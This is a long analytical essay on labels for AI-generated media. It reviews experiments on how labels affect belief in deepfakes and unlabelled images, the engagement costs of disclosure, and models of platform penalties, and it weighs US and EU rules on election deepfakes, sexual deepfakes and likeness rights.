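In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang found that labelling posts as AI-generated made accurate posts less credible and false posts more credible. They asked 433 people in China to rate the credibility of eight short posts about food safety and disease. GPT-4 had written all of them, four from accurate information and four from rumours that experts had debunked. Each post appeared either with or without a red notice that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". The notice lowered the credibility of accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale.

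Lin and Zhang suggest that the label made people think of machines as objective, which made false posts that sounded factual more believable. The same label may have made accurate posts seem cold and less well explained. They add that attitudes to AI are more favourable in China than in the West. On one of the two topics, the label increased belief in false posts less among people with a more negative view of AI, which fits this explanation.

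A simpler explanation may be that the notice only made people less sure of their own impressions. The researchers had chosen accurate posts that people in a pretest found credible and false posts that they found dubious, so less certainty would have moved both sets of ratings towards the middle of the scale, lowering them for accurate posts and raising them for false ones. Neither explanation has been tested directly. The result is a reason not to assume that labels always make people more sceptical, but one study of eight posts is weak evidence that labels generally make falsehoods more believable.

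### Why recordings and arguments differ

These results are less contradictory than they look, because a recording and an argument persuade people in different ways. A video of Carter confessing is evidence of a bribe only if Carter really confessed. Once viewers learn that software produced the confession, they have no more reason to suspect him than they did before watching it. An argument for paying student athletes depends on its facts and reasoning, which don't change when the reader learns who wrote it. Gallegos and colleagues also corrected the factual errors in their messages, so readers who ignored the label were not making a mistake.

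The figures broadly fit this account. Explicit warnings removed between about a fifth and two-thirds of a deepfake's effect on judgements of guilt. The reduction was smallest for the witness whose fraud convictions had already made people doubt her. The AI label on written arguments removed less than a fifth of their effect, and perhaps none of it. Authorship does sometimes matter to a text. Readers who can't check a news report have to rely on whoever wrote it, which may be why the British participants thought the labelled article less accurate.

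This comparison can't show whether the format made the difference, because the labels and outcomes also differed. The deepfake warnings filled the screen and explained that such videos show things that never happened, while the labels on arguments only named an author. The deepfake outcome was belief in guilt, which is a question of fact, whereas support for a policy depends partly on values. None of these studies presented the same false claim as a video and as a text, each with and without the same label, as a proper test would.

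Studies also disagree about how much recordings differ from other media. Dan found that fake videos of the scandals did substantial damage to the politician, while text-only versions did not. Barari, Lucas and Munger, in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, found deepfakes about as credible as the same kind of misinformation in text or audio. Both findings could be right, since the Pelosi and Buma videos show that a recording can hurt someone's reputation without being very credible.

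The Talarico ad mixes the two kinds of persuasion. Voters may reasonably hold his genuine old posts against him whatever label the ad carries. The smile and the "So true, so true" serve as evidence of how he feels about the posts now, and an AI label gives viewers a reason to disregard them. The label would therefore have failed if viewers still thought he enjoyed reading the posts, but not necessarily if they still found the ad fairly persuasive.

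### Why a known fake still has influence

Some of the continued influence may be reasonable. Suppose that a viewer thinks there is a probability *q* that the video is fake. Let *a* be how likely the viewer would think Carter's guilt if the video were certainly genuine, and *b* how likely without any video. The viewer's overall belief should then be

$$(1-q)\,a+q\,b.$$

A viewer who thinks the warning has probability *q* of being right should keep 1 − *q* of the video's effect. For example, a viewer who is 75 percent sure of the warning should keep a quarter of the effect.

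In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, people who read the specific warning rated the video as "probably" a deepfake on average. If "probably" means about 75 or 80 percent, doubt about the warning would justify keeping 20 to 25 percent of the video's effect, compared with the 37 percent that remained. The comparison is loose because a guilt rating is not a probability, but it suggests that ordinary doubt could explain a good part of the continued influence, though perhaps not all.

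People seemed reluctant to rely on the warning alone. Of those who accepted that the video was fake after seeing the specific warning, only 43 percent mentioned the warning as a reason, while 71 percent pointed to something in the video, such as a visual flaw. If viewers need to see a flaw before they believe a label, labels will become less effective as the flaws disappear.

The generic warning cut the guilt rating from 2.14 to 0.73, even though it did not make people more likely to think the video was a deepfake. Doubt about that particular video therefore can't explain the effect. The warning apparently made people more cautious about video in general.

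Spearing and colleagues draw on another explanation, which comes from research on misinformation. People build a mental model of an event, and a correction can leave a gap in it. If they reject the witness's story about the hit-and-run, for example, they no longer know who was driving. People find an incomplete story uncomfortable, so they keep using the discredited detail until something better replaces it. This explanation fits the hit-and-run case well but the Carter case less well. Nobody had reported a bribe before the video appeared, so rejecting the confession left nothing to explain.

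If the theory is right, a correction should work better when it supplies the missing information, for example by naming the real driver. An AI label takes away a reason to believe one account but never offers another. Dan's fact-checks may have succeeded partly because they gave people a replacement.

People thought less of Pelosi after a speech they did not believe she had given, and neither doubt nor a gap in the story explains this. Viewers may form an impression of a person while the video plays and keep it after concluding that the video is fake. Forgetting is unlikely to explain Clark and Lewandowsky's results, because their participants answered straight after the video, minutes after reading the warning.

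### Conditions that nobody has tested

The deepfake experiments tested stronger warnings than the labels most viewers see. Instagram's "AI info" label appears beside a post, if it is visible at all, and does not state that the person never said the words. None of these studies compared a label of that kind on a realistic video with a control group that never saw the fake, so the share of a deepfake's influence that remains under an ordinary label is unknown. Explicit warnings left between about a third and four-fifths of that influence, depending on the video and how the researchers introduced it. An ordinary label on the same video would probably leave more, even among viewers who notice it.

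The harm to Pelosi and Buma mostly faded within days, but over time people may also forget a label sooner than they forget a vivid scene. Repetition is a particular concern for campaign ads, which voters may see many times. Petrova reports that Americans who watched the deepfake twice thought even less of Pelosi than those who watched it once, although they found it no more believable. None of the studies repeated a labelled deepfake often enough to show whether repetition strengthens the effect of the label more than the effect of the scene.

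Public familiarity with AI is changing as well. Clark and Lewandowsky ran their experiments between 2022 and 2024, Wittenberg and colleagues in 2023, and Hameleers and colleagues in 2021. The Social Science Research Council's *The Persuasive Risks of Generative AI Misinformation and the Evidence on Countermeasures* describes a meta-analysis of 24 publications with 33,801 participants, which found that AI-written misinformation had become more credible in recent studies and that people had grown more sceptical of fake visuals. Viewers who already distrust video may need a label less, or may accept one more readily.

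All the fakes in these experiments were also entirely false. The harder case for a label is a video that mixes a person's real words with invented ones, as the Talarico ad does. To test this, researchers could show some voters only the old posts and others the ad, with or without a readable label, then ask them all what Talarico wrote and how he feels about it today.

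## What labels do to unlabelled content and to creators' willingness to disclose

Platforms label only some of the AI content they carry. In the 2026 audit of four platforms, a third of the deepfakes on risky topics had a label. The rest circulate in the same feeds, and viewers may trust them more because they have seen labels on other posts. Labels can also discourage creators from disclosing their use of AI if they expect to lose part of their audience.

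### How a missing label becomes a reason to trust

Labelling some AI-generated images can make unlabelled ones more believable, which is called the implied authenticity effect. Suppose a woman scrolls past several images marked "AI-generated" and then sees an unmarked picture of a politician at a riot. She assumes the platform would have labelled it if AI had made it. If the picture is AI-generated and someone has removed its label, the labels on the other images have made her more likely to believe it.

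Her reasoning is sound up to a point. Let *r* be the share of images in her feed that are real and *c* the share of fakes that the platform labels, and assume that it never labels a real image by mistake. The probability that an unlabelled image is real is then

$$\frac{r}{r+(1-r)(1-c)}.$$

If 80 percent of the images on a platform are real and the platform labels nothing, a viewer should be 80 percent sure that any given image is real. If the platform labels a third of the fakes, she should be 86 percent sure that an unlabelled image is real. But if she wrongly believes it labels 90 percent of them, she will be 98 percent sure, with only about a sixth of the doubt she should have. The danger therefore comes mostly from overestimating how many fakes the platform labels.

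People who want to deceive try harder to remove labels than people who post AI art do. This makes her position worse than the formula suggests, because the formula assumes that all fakes are equally likely to lose their labels.

### Twelve Instagram posts

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested this on 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Each participant saw twelve posts in random order, mostly about politics. Six contained real news photographs and six contained fakes (generated or altered images), such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six fakes, chosen at random, carried a label headed either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether the event shown had really happened, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from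 0 (definitely not) to 1 (definitely).

| Images rated | Change in rating due to labels |
|---|---|
| Fakes labelled "AI-generated" | −0.091 |
| Fakes labelled "Misleading" | −0.093 |
| All unlabelled images, after seeing a label | +0.019 |
| Unlabelled real photographs only | +0.024 |
| Unlabelled fakes only | +0.011 |

The two labels worked equally well, perhaps because the small print under "Misleading" also stated that AI had generated the media. Both reduced ratings by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect on unlabelled images was about a fifth as large, at 0.057 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.014 to 0.100).

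The increase was clear for real photographs, where it made people more accurate. For unlabelled fakes it was smaller and could be due to chance. Pawelczyk and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small to establish that the effect differs between the two kinds of image, so it does not rule out the effect for fakes whose labels have been removed.

There is also reason to expect a good fake to gain more than 0.011. These fakes had all circulated in roughly the previous year, fact-checkers had exposed them, and participants already doubted them. Without a label they averaged about 0.27, compared with 0.63 for the real photographs. Viewers who cannot tell a fake from a photograph cannot treat the two differently, so a very convincing fake should gain about as much as a photograph does.

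Even so, labels did more good than harm in this experiment. If a label lowers belief in a fake by *d* and its presence elsewhere raises belief in each unlabelled fake by *s*, labelling reduces average belief in fakes as long as the share labelled is above

$$\frac{s}{s+d}.$$

With *d* at 0.092 and *s* between 0.011 and 0.024, the threshold is 11 to 21 percent, and the platforms exceeded it by labelling a third. But people miss many labels on a real feed, which weakens each label's direct effect. A viewer who notices only an occasional label may still conclude that the platform labels AI content. If each label had half its direct effect in the experiment and *s* stayed the same, the threshold would be 19 to 34 percent, and it would be hard to tell whether labelling a third of deepfakes reduces belief in deepfakes overall.

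This calculation also gives every fake equal weight. A platform that labels a hundred harmless fantasies but misses one fabricated confession may have lowered average belief in fakes while making people more likely to believe the harmful one.

The participants were young (31 on average), well educated and skilled with the internet. Only four were 65 or older. People who know less about how patchy labelling is might rely on labels more, but this sample can't show whether they do.

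### Two reactions that cancel out

Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), in *It Works When It Works*, found less cause for concern. In their first online experiment, labels on political images made people think humans had been less involved in creating them, but did not change how true people thought the images were or whether they intended to engage with them. The second tested whether seeing labelled synthetic images made people more inclined to attribute later, unlabelled synthetic images to humans, and the total effect was close to zero.

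Sanderson and colleagues attribute the near-zero net effect to two offsetting reactions. Labels led people to infer that unlabelled images were authentic, as the theory predicts, but also reminded them that fakes were circulating, which made them more suspicious. The net effect is the firmer result because researchers can measure it by comparing randomly assigned groups, whereas separating the two reactions requires further assumptions. If this explanation is right, the balance could change. Viewers who came to believe that a platform labels every fake would trust its unlabelled images more, because they would no longer suspect that some were unmarked fakes.

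The largest test favours the implied authenticity effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two survey experiments in which 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. When only some of the AI media had labels, people rated unlabelled content as more authentic.

The three projects asked different questions, which may explain part of the disagreement. Pawelczyk and colleagues asked whether an event had happened, while Sanderson and colleagues asked about human involvement in making the image. Together, the results suggest that the effect exists but is small after a single session. People who use a platform daily for a year have far more opportunity to learn what a missing label means and how often it means nothing. Only platforms could easily measure this learning, and Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers push for AI labels* argues that platforms and AI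 developers must share more data about how labels affect audiences.

One possible remedy is to label genuine material too. Pawelczyk and colleagues took their hypothesis from a 2020 study by Gordon Pennycook and others, in which fact-checkers' warnings on some headlines made the headlines without warnings seem more accurate. Adding a "Verified" label to checked headlines removed that effect, because a missing label no longer implied that someone had checked the headline. Signed records from cameras could do the same for photographs, but bystanders whose phones don't sign pictures would then find it harder to convince anyone that their pictures are real.

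### Doubt about genuine material

Labels can also make people trust genuine material too little, most simply when a label is mistaken or forged. In Sanderson and colleagues' first experiment, an AI label made people think humans had played a smaller role in creating an image, whether or not AI had made it. A false label can therefore mislead people about the origin of a real photograph, although in this experiment it did not make them think the image was less true.

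In the experiments with 11,044 people, labelling an AI image made participants less likely to believe and share the post, even when its claim was true. Altay and Gilardi found a similar effect for headlines. A news outlet that labels an AI illustration may therefore make readers less likely to believe the story that goes with it.

People can suspect that content is AI-generated even when it has no label. Adena and colleagues found that readers who believed a news picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter and to rate the outlet highly, even when the picture was real. Labels modestly narrowed this gap. Readers' beliefs about the picture were not randomly assigned, so some may have called it fake because they already disliked the outlet.

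The more serious worry is that a politician caught on camera will call the recording a deepfake and be believed. Clark and Lewandowsky's generic warning gives this worry some indirect support, because it apparently made people more cautious about video in general. That caution helped John Carter, whose confession was fake, but it would also have helped a guilty man who had really confessed.

But a warning read just before a video is much stronger than a small label on some other post. Nearby labels made the real photographs in Pawelczyk and colleagues' study more credible. One of them, of Donald Trump in a safety vest, still averaged only 0.53 without a label. Many people already doubt odd-looking photographs, and labelling may not add much to that doubt. None of these experiments tested the effect directly by comparing how audiences who had and had not seen labels responded to a public figure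 denying a genuine recording.

### What disclosure costs the person who discloses

Engagement, such as likes and comments, helps determine how much a post's creator earns and how many people see the post. Carney, Riveros and Tully (2026) studied how engagement on TikTok changed after the platform introduced its AI disclosure policy, and ran eight experiments to find out why. They found that disclosure reduced engagement. According to Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*, a newsletter summary of the research, the TikTok analysis covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, and posts that people knew to be made with AI received 7 to 8 percent fewer likes.

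Carney and colleagues ruled out several obvious explanations, including a general dislike of AI and doubts about quality. They found that disclosure weakened viewers' one-sided emotional bond with the creator, partly because viewers assumed the creator had put in less effort. The loss disappeared when the AI tool seemed to require work.

*AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media* reports two experiments, with 325 and 371 participants, in which people viewed Instagram profiles whose pictures were labelled as human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. Sørensen, in the Copenhagen Business School article *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, reports that engagement was lower with both kinds of AI label, especially for emotional content. A photographer who uses AI to improve a real picture therefore also loses engagement by disclosing it.

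Sanderson and colleagues, by contrast, found no effect on intended engagement, and Wittenberg and colleagues found almost none on willingness to share. Both studied political or newsworthy images from sources that participants had no attachment to. This could explain the difference if Carney and colleagues are right that labels reduce engagement by weakening people's bond with a creator.

Political campaigns have a different reason not to disclose. Brennen told Marketplace that his team at New York University "saw AI labels hurt candidates that use generative AI", though the effects were small. The consultants' study of a mock mayoral ad had a similar result. A campaign that discloses clearly may therefore do worse than one that hides the same technique. Outside groups have less to fear from voters. When the NRSC released the Talarico ad, Republicans had not yet chosen their nominee, so offended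 viewers had no opposing candidate to punish.

Losing 7 percent of likes will not ruin an honest creator, but only creators who disclose lose them. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that lost engagement could discourage disclosure. The loss is also largest for the creators whose disclosure viewers most need. A comedian's AI sketch is still funny with a label, whereas a fabricated war video that attracts viewers only because they think it is real may lose nearly all its appeal. If implied authenticity is also at work, the video's maker avoids that loss by not disclosing and gains a little trust from other people's honest labels.

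### Detection and penalties

Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, offer a mathematical model of this choice. Take the value of a post that viewers believe to be human-made as 1. If its creator discloses AI use, the post keeps a fraction *f* of that value. If the creator conceals it, the platform detects it with probability *β*. Viewers who learn of the concealment then value the post at only *fk*, where *k* is below 1 because they trust the creator less, and the platform adds a penalty *p*. Production costs and the platform's commission are the same either way. Disclosure pays at least as well as concealment when

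$$f\ \ge\ (1-\beta)+\beta(fk-p),\qquad\text{or}\qquad p\ \ge\ \frac{1-\beta-f(1-\beta k)}{\beta}.$$

The next table applies this formula to two creators. The first loses 7 percent of a post's value by disclosing, roughly what the TikTok research found. The second is a deceiver who would lose 80 percent, an illustrative figure. For both, *k* is 0.8, as in an example by Wu and colleagues, who assume that platforms detect more than half of concealed AI content. The first two rows extend the formula to weaker detection.

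| Chance of detection | Penalty needed for the ordinary creator | Penalty needed for the deceiver |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.44 times the post's value | 7.2 times |
| 33% | none | 1.6 times |
| 60% | none | 0.5 times |
| 80% | none | 0.16 times |

Ordinary creators need little pressure to disclose. Once the chance of detection passes about 27 percent, the embarrassment of exposure outweighs the 7 percent they would save by concealing AI use. If viewers did not mind the concealment, a penalty of 14 percent of the post's value would be enough to make creators disclose when the chance of detection is one in three.

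Deceivers are much harder to deter. Removing an exposed fake takes away only the 16% of its value that remains after exposure, which deters its maker only if the platform catches four fakes in five. Removal is even weaker in practice because a fake often collects most of its views before anyone detects it. If the platform catches only a third of fakes, the penalty has to exceed everything the post could have earned, so it must also affect the creator's account or other income, or include legal liability. Even that may not deter people who post for political reasons from disposable accounts.

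Better detection reduces the penalty needed, but detectors also flag human work by mistake. In the model, wrongly accused creators can clear themselves through a free appeal, but Gao and colleagues found that very few platforms offer one.

Platforms may not want strict enforcement. Wu and colleagues calculate which penalty for concealment would earn a platform the most commission. When AI content has modest value, the best penalty is high enough to prevent all concealment. As its value rises, the platform earns more by tolerating some concealment, and eventually by setting the penalty at zero, because exposing popular AI posts reduces engagement. Once AI content is valuable enough to tempt creators to conceal it, more accurate detection also reduces the platform's profit. The model counts only this commission and leaves out fines, lawsuits and harm to the people depicted, so it describes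 how platforms might behave without outside pressure, which is an argument for setting penalties by law.

Weakly enforced disclosure rules have a poor record in influencer marketing, a similar field. The US Federal Trade Commission tells influencers to disclose their paid affiliations, which they also have a commercial reason to hide. Gies College of Business (2026) reports research finding that fewer than half of influencers on YouTube followed this guidance. The government had sent warning letters to some larger influencers, but smaller ones could escape notice.

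Regulators and platforms could also make disclosure less harmful to creators. YouTube has promised not to demote labelled videos, though this doesn't change how viewers react to the label. Carney and colleagues' results suggest that creators would lose less if they could state what work they had put in. Automatic labels go further because they don't depend on the creator's choice. The generator marks the file and the platform reads the mark. But people who want to deceive can still strip the mark, and making disclosure less harmful gives them no reason to keep it.

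## Which wrongs disclosure can remove and which it leaves

Better technology and stricter enforcement could repair many of the earlier failures, from stripped metadata to unread captions. But even if every viewer read the label and believed it, it would not follow that the content was acceptable. That conclusion needs an argument, which has four premises:

1. Deceptive content wrongs people by giving them false beliefs.
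2. A disclosure tells those people that AI generated the content.
3. People who know this form no false belief about the event shown.
4. The content wrongs nobody in any other way.

If all four hold, nothing remains to object to. Each is true of some fakes and false of others.

### False beliefs and the people they wrong

Causing a false belief is not always wrong, since people who buy a ticket to a magic show have agreed to be fooled. A failed attempt to deceive can still wrong people, as when someone publishes a fake confession hoping voters will believe it and they all see through it. Kantian philosophers explain both cases by saying that a deceiver tries to steer other people's decisions without letting them judge for themselves, a chance the magician's audience has already had.

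A campaign can therefore comply with a labelling rule and still try to deceive. If it adds a label because its lawyers insist, but in a size chosen so that voters will miss it, the label is no sign of good faith. The NRSC may have chosen faint lettering for the Talarico ad to hide the disclosure, or may have copied the format from its earlier ads without much thought. Outsiders can't tell which, so lawmakers have good reason to go by what viewers are likely to believe, and the first premise is accurate enough for that purpose.

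A label can meet the maker's obligation to the audience without meeting the obligation to the person shown. For example, a fake video of a politician confessing to corruption wrongs both the viewers it misleads and the politician they now believe is corrupt. A viewer who ignores a clear label has little to complain about, since he had the information in front of him. But the politician is harmed as much as if there had been no label, and could do nothing to make the viewer read it.

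### Whose belief counts

A disclosure never informs everyone, so a rule has to specify whose impression matters. California's AB 2839 and Hawaii's Act 191, two election laws that federal judges later struck down, used the same standard. American consumer law and the EU's AI Act use others.

| Rule | Whose impression counts |
|---|---|
| AB 2839 and Act 191 | A reasonable person |
| US consumer advertising law | A reasonable consumer, or a reasonable member of the group that the ad targets |
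| EU AI Act, chatbots | A reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person |
| EU AI Act, deepfakes | The whole audience that the publisher can foresee, including children and older people |

The two European standards differ on purpose. In its July 2026 guidelines, the European Commission rejects a hypothetical average person as the test for deepfakes. Content may count as a deepfake even if it would fool only the less experienced members of its foreseeable audience, whether or not the publisher meant to fool anyone.

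Whether a label has worked can depend on whether we judge it by its effect on the typical viewer or on every viewer. Suppose a million people see a video, and its label informs 70 percent of them that AI made it. The label passes a test based on the typical viewer, but 300,000 people still don't know. If the video is a fabricated confession, the politician shown in it faces the consequences of what those people believe.

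One objection to giving the most credulous viewers so much weight is that some people will believe almost anything, and a rule built around them would let their reactions determine what everyone else may publish. The European standard is easier to accept because it only triggers a duty to label, but it would be very harsh as a test for banning content. The Commission also counts only the audience that a publisher can foresee, so a company that shows a fake of its chief executive in a staff newsletter doesn't have to consider how the general public would interpret it. A campaign that posts to an open social media account can't rely on that limit.

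American advertising law takes a middle position. The Federal Trade Commission judges an ad by its overall impression. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, an ad can be deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers. Fine print does not necessarily correct a misleading headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline.

The same agency's guides used to let advertisers show customers with exceptional results, such as dramatic weight loss, as long as the ad carried a disclaimer like "results not typical". The agency's research then found that many consumers who saw such disclaimers still expected similar results. In 2009 it withdrew the permission, and advertisers who feature an unusual result now generally have to state what results people can expect. This replaced a notice about the evidence with information about the facts, roughly as if a label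 reading "AI-generated" were changed to "he never said this".

These rules cover commerce. Political speech has much stronger constitutional protection, and the agency does not police campaign ads. But the test of overall impression is still a sensible moral standard, and the Talarico ad would fail it. The face and voice give the impression that Talarico is speaking, and faded lettering in a corner does not change that for most people.

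### When someone else drops the label

In July 2024 the conservative commentator Christopher Kohls posted a fake ad for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024), the video used real clips of Harris with an AI copy of her voice, which talked about being the "ultimate diversity hire" and admitted to ignorance and incompetence. Kohls called the video a parody when he posted it, but Elon Musk then shared it on X without that word. The disclosure stayed in Kohls's own post, so the video could spread without it even though nobody had erased it.

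It seems unfair to blame Kohls for Musk leaving out the label. A novelist does no wrong when a stranger passes off a chapter as a real diary. Similarly, the person who presents a labelled fake as real is the one who deceives. If makers were held responsible for every copy, honest satirists would give up while anonymous deceivers carried on. The Commission leans this way. When publishers decide whether content counts as a deepfake, they need not consider people outside the foreseeable audience whom third parties may reach. Publishers outside the EU have no duty when their content reaches the EU through channels they could neither foresee nor control.

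Makers can often foresee that a label will be lost. Watermark removers are easy to find, and anyone who posts a funny or shocking video hopes people will share it. Some makers also gain from the loss. If a campaign labels an attack ad and supporters spread clips without the label, the campaign benefits from a deception it did not carry out. The Commission's guidelines address part of this problem. Under them, disclosure is due to each new person who sees the content, not just the first audience, and publishers who work through distributors should take proportionate steps to keep the label visible, for example through contract terms.

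The law of negligence offers a way between these positions. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that people are careless if they skip a precaution that would cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Applied to a label that is harder to remove, the maker should use it if

$$B<(p_0-p_1)\,L.$$

Here *B* is the burden of the sturdier label on the maker, *p*₀ is the chance that an unlabelled copy will spread if the maker uses the weaker label, *p*₁ is the chance if the maker uses the sturdier one, and *L* is the harm that such a copy would do. If moving the label from the corner to the middle of the frame cuts the chance from 30 to 10 percent, the maker should move it unless the burden is greater than a fifth of that harm. Even an ugly label seems justified for an AI-generated nuclear explosion, which could cause panic, but probably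 not for a clip of a politician dancing badly.

Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the formula puts the responsibility in about the right place. Makers are responsible for failing to take easy precautions, but not for a determined stranger who removes or hides a good label. Their responsibility also continues after publication. A maker who learns that an unlabelled copy is fooling people can usually post a correction with very little effort. Some philosophers count knowingly leaving people with a false belief as deception, particularly if one helped to cause it.

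Kohls had acted in good faith, but that left the people who saw Musk's post without the disclosure no better informed. A legislature or company deciding in advance whether to permit a kind of fake has to take such viewers into account, whoever is to blame.

### Knowing that AI made it

A viewer who knows that a video is AI-generated can still be wrong about the event it shows. Under the Commission's guidelines, content is authentic if it is what it purports to be in its source or how it was made, and truthful if what it represents is factually correct. The label "AI-generated" means only that the content is not authentic, so viewers cannot infer from it that the event never happened.

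A label may even mislead viewers about what it doesn't mention. The philosopher Paul Grice pointed out that listeners assume a speaker is giving them the information they need, and so read meaning into what the speaker leaves out. If a campaign admits only that AI made the pictures, viewers may reasonably suppose that the rest is accurate. The experiments on labels have not tested this, but the Talarico ad encourages that inference because the posts are genuine and the narrator calls the performance a reading.

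Whether the third premise is true therefore depends on the label's wording. It is false for many process labels and much closer to the truth for Michigan's disclaimer, which states that the speech or conduct did not occur. Even for that disclaimer the premise is not fully true, since explicit warnings left a substantial part of a deepfake's influence intact.

### Sexual images without consent

The fourth premise fails most clearly for sexual deepfakes. In January 2026 the US Senate passed the *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, a bill that would let people sue anyone who knowingly makes, shares or solicits a realistic sexual fake of them without their consent. A label would be no defence, because the bill counts a fake as an "intimate digital forgery" regardless of any label, accompanying information or setting that indicates it is not authentic. According to the bill's findings, labels do not mitigate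 the harm.

Liability under the bill depends on consent. The person shown must prove that he or she did not consent and that the defendant knew this or recklessly disregarded it. A successful claimant can choose fixed damages of $150,000, or $250,000 if the conduct was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. The bill also covers people who make a fake but never show it to anyone, if making it harmed the person shown or was reasonably likely to. In that case there is no audience to be deceived or to read a label.

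One explanation of the wrong is that being seen in this way is humiliating, even if the body shown is not really the victim's and viewers are not fooled. When teenagers pass round a labelled fake of a classmate, she is humiliated even though they know it is fake. The bill's findings describe victims who lose control over their likeness, withdraw from public life and fear that the people they meet have seen the images, all of which can happen even if the label is clear and never removed.

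The bill applies only to fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic image. Realism can matter even if it is irrelevant whether viewers believe the image. A photographic fake exposes a person in a way that a crude drawing does not, even to viewers who know it is fake, and it becomes more dangerous once somebody crops off the label. The restriction also excludes cartoons and most art.

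The DEFIANCE Act is not yet law. CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* reports that it was still stalled in the House of Representatives on 17 November 2026, when Hilton told reporters that more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online. The Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025 as *Public Law 119-12*, already makes publishing such images a federal crime. Its definition uses a similar test of whether a reasonable person could tell the fake from an authentic image "when viewed as a whole", but does not mention labels. A defendant could argue that large lettering across a picture makes it distinguishable. The argument would be weak if the notice were beside the image or easy to crop out. The DEFIANCE Act would rule out this argument altogether, but only for civil claims under that Act.

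Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification", the use of AI to undress people in pictures, targets the tools. It passed in May 2026 with 197 legislators in favour and one against. Elon Musk's company xAI sued five days before the ban was due to take effect, and twice failed to have it suspended, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). In the second ruling, the judge reasoned that a company that truly feared irreparable harm would have sued sooner, which does not settle whether the ban is constitutional. A guest on an MPR News programme (2026) thought Minnesota had a stronger case than California had for its election law, because political speech has much more protection than intimate images do.

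### Likeness and ridicule

People can also object to the use of their face and voice. If a mattress company puts a clearly labeled digital copy of an actor in a commercial without permission, customers are not deceived, but the company has taken a performance it would otherwise have had to pay for, and the actor has lost the choice of what to endorse. The label does not remove this wrong because the actor still has not given permission. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that a bill the committee advanced in June 2026 would require platforms to take down deepfakes that the person portrayed had not licensed.

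Permission is a poor test for political criticism, because politicians could refuse it and so control how opponents and satirists depict them. Some of the states that give people a property-like right in their likeness therefore exempt political campaigns. The right makes most sense where a fake replaces paid work or implies an endorsement, and least where it comments on someone's public conduct.

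Humiliation raises a similar problem, because much satire is meant to ridicule. A rule against all humiliating fakes would forbid a good deal of legitimate mockery along with the sexual images. The distinction seems to depend on what the humiliation is about. A fake that mocks a senator's votes is a response to the senator's conduct in office, whereas a fake of the same senator naked responds to nothing and exposes something that holding office does not open to public discussion. People will disagree about the many cases in between, such as a fake that mocks a politician's grief or disability.

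The poll on AI videos of political opponents found that most voters objected even to disclosed ones, so most seem to see some wrong besides deception. This is evidence that people reject the fourth premise, but not that they are right to reject it. Some may have objected only because they doubted that a disclosure would work.

### States that require disclaimers and states that prohibit

More than 30 American states had passed a law on AI in political advertising by June 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). Most of these laws, including New Mexico's and Mississippi's, require a disclaimer. Others, including Maryland's and Texas's, prohibit realistic impersonation that aims to deceive voters. A third group, including Montana's and Virginia's, lets people sue over an imitation of their face or voice much as they would over a trademark or copyright.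 No federal rules cover the subject, and Shapanka, in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, sees no consensus emerging among the states.

These approaches rest on different views of the argument. A state that requires only a disclaimer accepts all four premises, at least for politics. Giving people a right to their likeness means rejecting the fourth. A prohibition might reflect doubt about any of the last three.

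The line between disclaimers and prohibitions is less sharp in practice. The bans in Texas and Maryland apply only when the maker intends to deceive, and a large, clear label would be good evidence of no such intent, though a faint one would not help much. Such a ban may therefore work like a disclosure condition with a demanding, unwritten standard for the label. The drawback is that a campaign can't know beforehand what will satisfy a jury. Under a disclaimer law, campaigns know what label they need, but they can comply with wording that leaves voters mistaken about the event.

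### The case for satire

California's AB 2839 prohibited realistic election fakes likely to harm a candidate, and exempted satire and parody only if they carried a label. Kohls challenged the law, and the satirical website The Babylon Bee and a third plaintiff later joined him. In August 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held the law unconstitutional in its *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025).

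The court accepted that deepfakes threaten elections and that California had a compelling interest in regulating them. But AB 2839 treated speech differently according to its content, punishing fakes that hurt a candidate, for instance, but not fakes that flattered one. Such a law survives only if it uses the least restrictive means available, and the court thought California had less restrictive options. People can already sue for defamation. The state could also have limited the ban to false statements about when and where to vote, let only the injured candidates sue rather than anyone who received a fake, or relied on fact-checks and replies.

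Some of these alternatives are weaker than they sound. A defamation case will rarely finish before the election. Fact-checks repaired most of the damage in one experiment on deepfakes of politicians but not in another. California's expert testified that such misinformation spreads too fast for governments to counter it. The plaintiffs' expert answered that crowdsourced notes on social media already work at scale, and the court held that the state had not shown otherwise.

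The judge wrote that a compulsory disclaimer on parody "would kill the joke". The label had to stay up for the whole video, in type at least as large as the largest type in the video, according to an earlier ruling in the case quoted in Techdirt's *Court Quickly Rejects California’s Deepfake Law As Blatantly Unconstitutional*. On Kohls's videos, the label would have filled the screen.

This objection is strong against that label but weaker against labels in general. Kohls had himself called the Harris video a parody, and millions of people still found it funny enough to watch. His defenders can fairly reply that he chose the word and kept it out of the video itself, while California would have dictated the label's wording and put it over his work. The court also held that the state needs an exceptionally good reason to compel even accurate statements outside commerce, so a smaller label might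 not have saved the law.

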